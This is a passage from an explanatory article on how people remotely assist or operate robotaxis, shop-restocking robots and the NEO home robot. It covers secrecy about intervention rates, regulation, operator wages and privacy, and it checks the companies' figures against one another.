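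The companies also differ in working hours, which Markey's office left out of its main findings. According to Interiano, Aurora's specialists work 12-hour shifts, day or night. May Mobility's staff work shifts of 7 hours 45 minutes, with a 10-minute break after every 75 minutes, and Tesla's staff do about seven and a half hours of active work. Fatigue late in a night shift could easily slow an operator's reactions by more than 100 ms.

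### Why the companies keep their assistance rates secret

None of the seven companies would say how often its cars need help. Waymo argues that the figures would show competitors how its engineering is progressing. Tesla cites trade secrets, and Nuro adds that details could weaken security and privacy. Aurora calls its operational details proprietary and says only that the frequency varies. Motional and Zoox gave no reason.

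Nicole DuPuis, May Mobility's policy lead, writes that the rate of help requests changes quickly as the technology improves, and that comparisons would be misleading without a standard measure. She has a point about comparisons, because a cautious car that requests help before crossing every dark junction sends more requests than a reckless one that crosses without help.

Markey's letters note that a former Waymo operator reportedly said in 2021 that he had to intervene about 30 times a day, while Waymo reported 21 disengagements over more than 600,000 miles in 2020. The letters call the discrepancy unexplained, but the two figures may cover different events, since a car can get an answer from a person without switching off its own software. Regulators have good reason to define a common measure, but the lack of one doesn't justify publishing nothing.

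Motional came closest to giving a figure. Samuel Wempe, who handles its government relations, writes that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% now. He presents this as progress, but that share could fall without the cars needing less help overall. Suppose Motional's cars sent 1,000 requests over some distance in 2022, 900 of them about obstacles. If the number of other requests is still 100, the total over the same distance has fallen to about 106, including about six about obstacles. But Wempe's percentages would also fit an unchanged total of 1,000, with other requests up from 100 to 940.

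Missy Cummings, the engineering professor who studied fan-out with Mitchell, gives a less flattering explanation. According to Futurism, she told Wired that companies have an incentive to hide the numbers because they would reveal "how not-capable these systems really are". A company with a very low rate would have a reason to advertise it, as Waymo does with its crash record, and none of the seven has. This gives her explanation some support but doesn't prove it, because a company with a good rate might still fear unfair comparisons or want to withhold the information from rivals.

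The argument for secrecy is weakest for remote driving. Tesla could publish the number of takeovers and the distance its staff drove. Those two numbers probably wouldn't help a competitor build a better car, but they would be enough to compare the five crashes with the amount of remote driving.

### The law on remote assistance and remote driving

The United States has no federal standard for either arrangement. Companies must report crashes to NHTSA under an order issued in 2021, which is how Tesla's remote-driving crashes came to light. The order doesn't require them to report ordinary requests for help. According to Markey's letters, no federal or state law explicitly requires remote operators to be sober on duty. The companies have their own rules, and several test staff for drugs or alcohol.

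On 31 March 2026, Senator Edward J. Markey's office asked NHTSA to investigate the industry's practices, while granting that remote assistants are "not inherently unsafe" and may be an important backup. It also announced that day that Markey was preparing a bill on where remote staff may work, how much delay is acceptable, what qualifications they need and what companies must report.

A broader proposal, the SELF DRIVE Act, could have the opposite effect. Representatives Bob Latta and Debbie Dingell released a discussion draft in 2026. According to FreightWaves' *2026 AV bill a game changer for heavy trucking*, it would override state restrictions on automated vehicles and replace NHTSA's reporting order with a national repository. Companies running automated trucks would report certain crashes and the miles travelled in commercial service, but these records wouldn't show how often a vehicle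 needed human help. If Congress also overrode state rules on remote staff without writing its own, remote operation would be less regulated than it is now.

State rules vary. California's Department of Motor Vehicles sets training requirements for remote operators, which Zoox says it meets. Nuro says the department reviews its California-based assistants and adds them to the company's permits. A California law passed in 2024 requires companies, from July 2026, to provide a telephone line for emergency responders and a two-way voice link in each driverless car. Markey wrote in his letters that Florida is the only state that requires remote operators to be in the United States, but he relied on a 2020 paper, so other states may have since done the same.

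Germany regulates remote supervision and remote driving separately. Its 2021 law on autonomous driving requires a "technical supervisor", who can switch the vehicle off or approve a manoeuvre it proposes but doesn't have to drive it. If the radio link fails, the vehicle must reach a minimal risk condition by itself. Another regulation, in force since December 2025, allows people to drive vehicles remotely in approved areas under a five-year trial. Germany thus treats remote driving as a service that needs its own approval, whereas Tesla uses it as a last resort for a car that normally drives itself.

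In the United Kingdom, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for licensed operators responsible for detecting and dealing with problems during journeys with no driver on board. Parliament left much of the detail to later regulations. The Law Commission of England and Wales had advised the government in 2023 to prohibit remote driving from abroad, partly because British courts would struggle to prosecute a driver in another country.

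The Act also defines a vehicle as travelling autonomously when its own equipment is in control and nobody is monitoring it with a view to immediate intervention. A Waymo waiting for a remote agent's answer could meet that definition, since agents don't watch the car between requests, but a Tesla being driven by someone in Palo Alto could not.

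## Shop and home robots that people take over through a headset

A shop robot that drops a drink can safely wait for help, unlike a robotaxi in traffic. Telexistence, a Tokyo company whose robots restock drinks in Japanese convenience stores, relies on operators in a Manila office to take over remotely.

The idea is older than these robots. In 2019 the Tokyo Metropolitan Government described a future in which shop robots had operators abroad, so workers in different time zones could keep the shops open around the clock. Telexistence's first shop robot, the Model-T, was entirely teleoperated. Super Punch's *From 2020, an article about remotely operated humanoid robots stacking shelves* (2024) quotes a CNN report in which a "pilot" wore a virtual-reality headset and gloves that let them feel what the robot was holding.

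Its successor, TX SCARA, mostly runs on its own policy, probably in part because its job is so narrow. Oitzman's *Restocking robots deployed in 300 Japanese convenience stores* (2022) says the robot works inside a shop's cold compartment, restocking it day and night. It can restock up to 1,000 bottles and cans a day, according to Robotics & Automation News' *Telexistence to install AI re-stocking robots in 300 convenience stores across Japan*. The software uses past sales records to decide which drinks to restock first.

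### How a dropped can reaches Manila

An October 2025 report by the news site Rest of World, excerpted by Human Progress, describes the Manila office. Around 60 young people there work for Astro Robotics, which supplies operators and monitors the robots 24 hours a day. When a robot drops a can, a worker puts on a headset and uses joysticks to help recover it. The headset shows video streamed from the shop, according to NVIDIA, which supplies computing hardware for the robots. The operator has full manual control, and the shop's staff can carry on with their work.

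Public accounts don't make clear whether the software sends a help request or a person has to notice the fallen can. Nobody can closely watch dozens of robots at once, so the software probably detects most failures. An operator may spot some that it misses, which would make the arrangement mixed-initiative.

Returning control to the robot should be simpler than it was for Sellner's assembly robots, because stocking each drink is a separate short job, with no long sequence of steps for the operator to disrupt. Once the can is out of the way, the robot can start on the next one. The software must still record whether the operator shelved the can or set it aside, because Telexistence counts what its robots stock.

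### Checking the figures

Accounts differ on how often the robots need help. NVIDIA writes that the robots restock drinks automatically more than 98% of the time, which leaves less than 2% for humans. Slashdot's *Japanese Convenience Stores Are Hiring Robots Run By Workers in the Philippines*, a summary of the Rest of World report, says operators step in about 4% of the time. The two figures may come from different years or count different things. NVIDIA has a commercial interest in the robots' success, and the 4% presumably also came from one of the companies, because a visitor to the office couldn't have measured it. No outsider appears to have checked either figure.

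Outsource Accelerator's *Filipinos steer Japan's robots as AI jobs move offshore*, another summary of the report, says that each operator handles up to 50 robots. This would be a remarkable fan-out, and it is hard to square with the 4%:

- If 4% means the share of drinks, 50 robots that each handle 1,000 drinks a day need 2,000 rescues a day. With one operator always on duty, each rescue could take at most 43 s on average, including the time to put on the headset.
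- If 4% means the share of running time, two of the 50 robots need help at any moment when all are running. One operator could serve at most 25 robots, even with no time lost between them.

Fifty is therefore more likely to be the number of robots an operator monitors than the number one person could rescue unaided. The size of the workforce also suggests fewer robots per operator. Telexistence has robots in just over 300 shops. If each shop has one robot and the 60 operators work in three equal shifts, there are about 15 robots for each operator on duty. The operators may have other work besides rescues, so this ratio is only a rough guide to how much help the robots need.

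Some reports don't distinguish occasional help from constant control. The Portugal News (2025) writes that "each robot is controlled from Manila", which fits the Model-T better than a robot that restocks at least 96% of drinks by itself.

### Pay and working conditions

The operators earn between $250 and $315 a month, according to Slashdot's summary. That is roughly $1.60 to $2 an hour for a 160-hour month. Outsource Accelerator compares the monthly wage with a call-centre agent's pay. Monitoring the robots around the clock requires somebody to work at night, because Manila is only one hour behind Tokyo.

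At those wages, 60 operators cost $15,000 to $18,900 a month, or about $50 to $63 per shop. Halving rescues would save at most about $30 per shop in wages, so cheap labour weakens the financial case for improving the policy. The calculation leaves out training, equipment and Astro Robotics' own margin, which could easily add up to more than the wages.

The operators also help train the software meant to replace them. Juan Paolo Villonco, who runs Astro Robotics, has presented the work as an opportunity for the Philippines, and in Manila Bulletin's *Transforming work* (2023) he hoped the partnership would create many technology jobs. The company then had just over 30 people controlling robots, so its workforce had roughly doubled by the Rest of World report. Adding robots can create jobs for a while even if each robot needs less help. But if the failure rate halves, Telexistence has to double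 the number of robots to keep the same number of operators busy with rescues.

A low failure rate with drinks is also weak evidence of how often a robot will fail at other jobs. Telexistence and Seven-Eleven Japan are developing a humanoid robot for shops, and a robot with more varied tasks will probably need more help, at least at first.

### A home robot with a scheduled operator

The Californian company 1X sells NEO, a humanoid robot meant for household chores. It opened pre-orders in October 2025 at $20,000, or $499 a month by subscription. *NEO Home Robot*, the launch statement by Jang, Sleeper and Børnich (2025), says early owners will get a robot that can open doors for guests, fetch things and turn off the lights. For a chore NEO doesn't know, the owner can book a session with a "1X Expert", an employee who guides the robot remotely.

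The Expert does more than guide NEO. They wear a headset, see through the two wide-angle cameras in the robot's head and control its movements, according to SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, a Czech account from late 2026. The owner can also operate the robot this way from anywhere, using a phone app and a headset.

Unlike the rescues in Japan, these sessions are arranged in advance by the owner and don't require a failure first. TechRadar's *You can pre-order this charming Neo Home Robot today* says it is unclear what happens if NEO gets stuck, falls or knocks something over. An operator might be able to fix the problem quickly, but 1X promises that nobody can connect without the owner's approval. If the owner is in a meeting, NEO may have to stay on the floor. The company could let owners give standing permission for emergencies, but they would lose some privacy.

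1X reduces the danger by limiting what its NEO robot may do. SMARTmania reports that cooking is blocked at first, and Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot 'NEO' Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* reports that NEO can't pick up hot, sharp or very heavy things.

An Expert session also requires one operator per robot for its full length. If an operator cost 1X $30 an hour (an invented figure), a $499 monthly subscription would pay for less than 17 hours of sessions, or about 33 minutes a day, with nothing left for the robot itself. 1X therefore has a much stronger financial reason than Telexistence to make its robot autonomous. An opinion article in The Robot Report suggests selling the remote labour itself instead, with operators working through robots in homes, hotels and care facilities. That would be cheaper with operators paid Manila wages, but 1X has told buyers that its Experts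 work in the United States.

### What the owner agrees to

The main privacy controls, according to 1X's statements and press reports, are these:

- The owner must give consent each time an Expert connects and can end the session at any time, as AI News reports.
- Lights around NEO's ears change colour while an Expert is connected.
- The software can blur people so that the Expert doesn't see them.
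- The owner can mark areas of the home that the robot may not enter.

Each control has limits. SMARTmania notes that blurring a face leaves the letters on the table readable, and that a robot barred from the bathroom can't clean it. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* says that the operator can hear through the robot as well as see, and blurring the picture doesn't affect the sound. Also, only the owner gives consent. The ear lights can warn a child or a visitor, but only if they know what the colours mean.

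The other issue is what 1X does with the recordings. The company's published answers, quoted in TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers*, say that owners can opt out of helping to improve NEO, and that 1X doesn't sell the data or use it to build a profile of them. But Bernt Børnich, the chief executive, made sharing sound like a condition of buying the robot when he told the Wall Street Journal that buyers accept a "social contract". "If we don't have your data, we can't make the product better," he said, as quoted in Unpublished's *NEO the first 'consumer-ready humanoid robot' will do your chores* (2025). He has also acknowledged that a security breach is always possible, according to The Jerusalem Post.

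People who paid the $200 deposit at launch accepted 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025), which contain no clause on remote operation. The terms refer to the company's privacy policy and to separate Terms of Sale, which 1X presents only at the time of purchase. 1X's *Privacy Policy* (2025), in the version from the day before the launch, covers things like payment details and website activity but doesn't mention the robot's cameras, its microphones or Expert sessions. The pre-order terms also describe product information on the website as a general illustration, not a warranty, so the promised controls were arguably not binding at that stage. The Terms of Sale or a later privacy policy may give owners firmer rights. Buyers would need to check whether those documents specify how long 1X keeps recordings and who may watch them. No outside audit of the blurring or the access controls appears to be public.

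### How much NEO does by itself

In the best-known test of NEO, a Wall Street Journal reporter spent a day with the robot at 1X's headquarters in October 2025. Fortune (2026) and SlashGear's *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real* both report that it did none of its tasks autonomously. Under human control, NEO took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and two minutes to fold one piece of clothing, and it nearly fell over while closing the dishwasher. These results show the limits of the hardware and the remote controls, but not how good NEO's policy was.

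Since then 1X has made much larger claims. In January, 1X (2026) announced a "World Model" that generates video of what the robot should do next and then converts it into movements. One of its researchers said this could turn "any prompt into a fully autonomous robot action", including tasks the robot had never seen. The company showed NEO ironing a shirt and opening a sliding door, but its announcement doesn't include success rates or the number of attempts each demonstration took.

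Børnich has been more cautious. He expected NEO to do most tasks autonomously during 2026, though not very well at first, and admitted that remote operators would do most of the early work. Notebookcheck's *1X NEO* notes that the company hasn't specified which functions will be fully autonomous.

Experience in customers' homes would settle much of this, but there may not be any yet. Oitzman reported that in the spring of 2026 the factory's robots were going to 1X's own research and to tests in employees' homes. Børnich wrote in 1X's *NEO Factory* that those tests would expand and work would continue until the product was "ready for the general audience". heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026* reported a plan to supply the first private customers by the end of the year. *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом*, published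 in the Russian technology magazine Компьютерра on 25 October 2026, described NEO as already on sale but working under an operator in a headset. A robot can be on sale long before it reaches a customer, however. No reliable public report appears to confirm a delivery, so NEO's autonomy in ordinary homes is unknown.

### Rescue, training data and demonstrations

The word "teleoperated" has three uses, and we can learn very different things about a robot from each. One is rescue, where an operator takes over after the policy has failed, so the number of rescues per thousand attempts is a useful measure of how good the policy is. Telexistence's 2% or 4% is a rescue rate, despite its faults.

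People also operate robots to collect training data, and they may then do the whole task even if the robot could do it alone. The Miami Herald's *Silicon Valley's humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* describes Fernando Flores, who works for the San Francisco startup Encord. He can spend eight hours a day making a robot arm pour the same cup of coffee, tipping the coffee back into the pot by hand each time. He says the repetition can cause some discomfort. His hours at the controls don't measure how often a policy fails, because he isn't stepping in after failures.

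In a NEO Expert session, a remote operator does a chore for the owner, such as folding laundry, and 1X gets a recording of how to do it. The number of these sessions would be a poor measure of the robot's control policy unless 1X reported the chores NEO tried and failed separately from those it never attempted.

In a demonstration, the operator's job is to make the robot look capable. At a Tesla event in October 2024, Optimus robots poured drinks and chatted with guests while remote operators did part of the work, which Elon Musk didn't mention on stage, according to SMARTmania. The practice seems to be common. Chris Matthieu of RealSense, which makes cameras for robots, said at a 2026 robotics summit in Boston that most humanoids on show were either teleoperated or following very specific paths, according to University of Georgia's *Robots pour cocktails and run marathons, but still can't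 multitask*. His remark is one insider's impression rather than a count, but it is a good reason to ask who is in control before judging a robot from a video.

A lost connection can reveal whether a robot can function without its operator. SlashGear describes a Tesla robot that collapsed on camera in December 2025, apparently because its operator had disconnected. If that was the cause, the robot had no working policy to take over, even to keep it standing.
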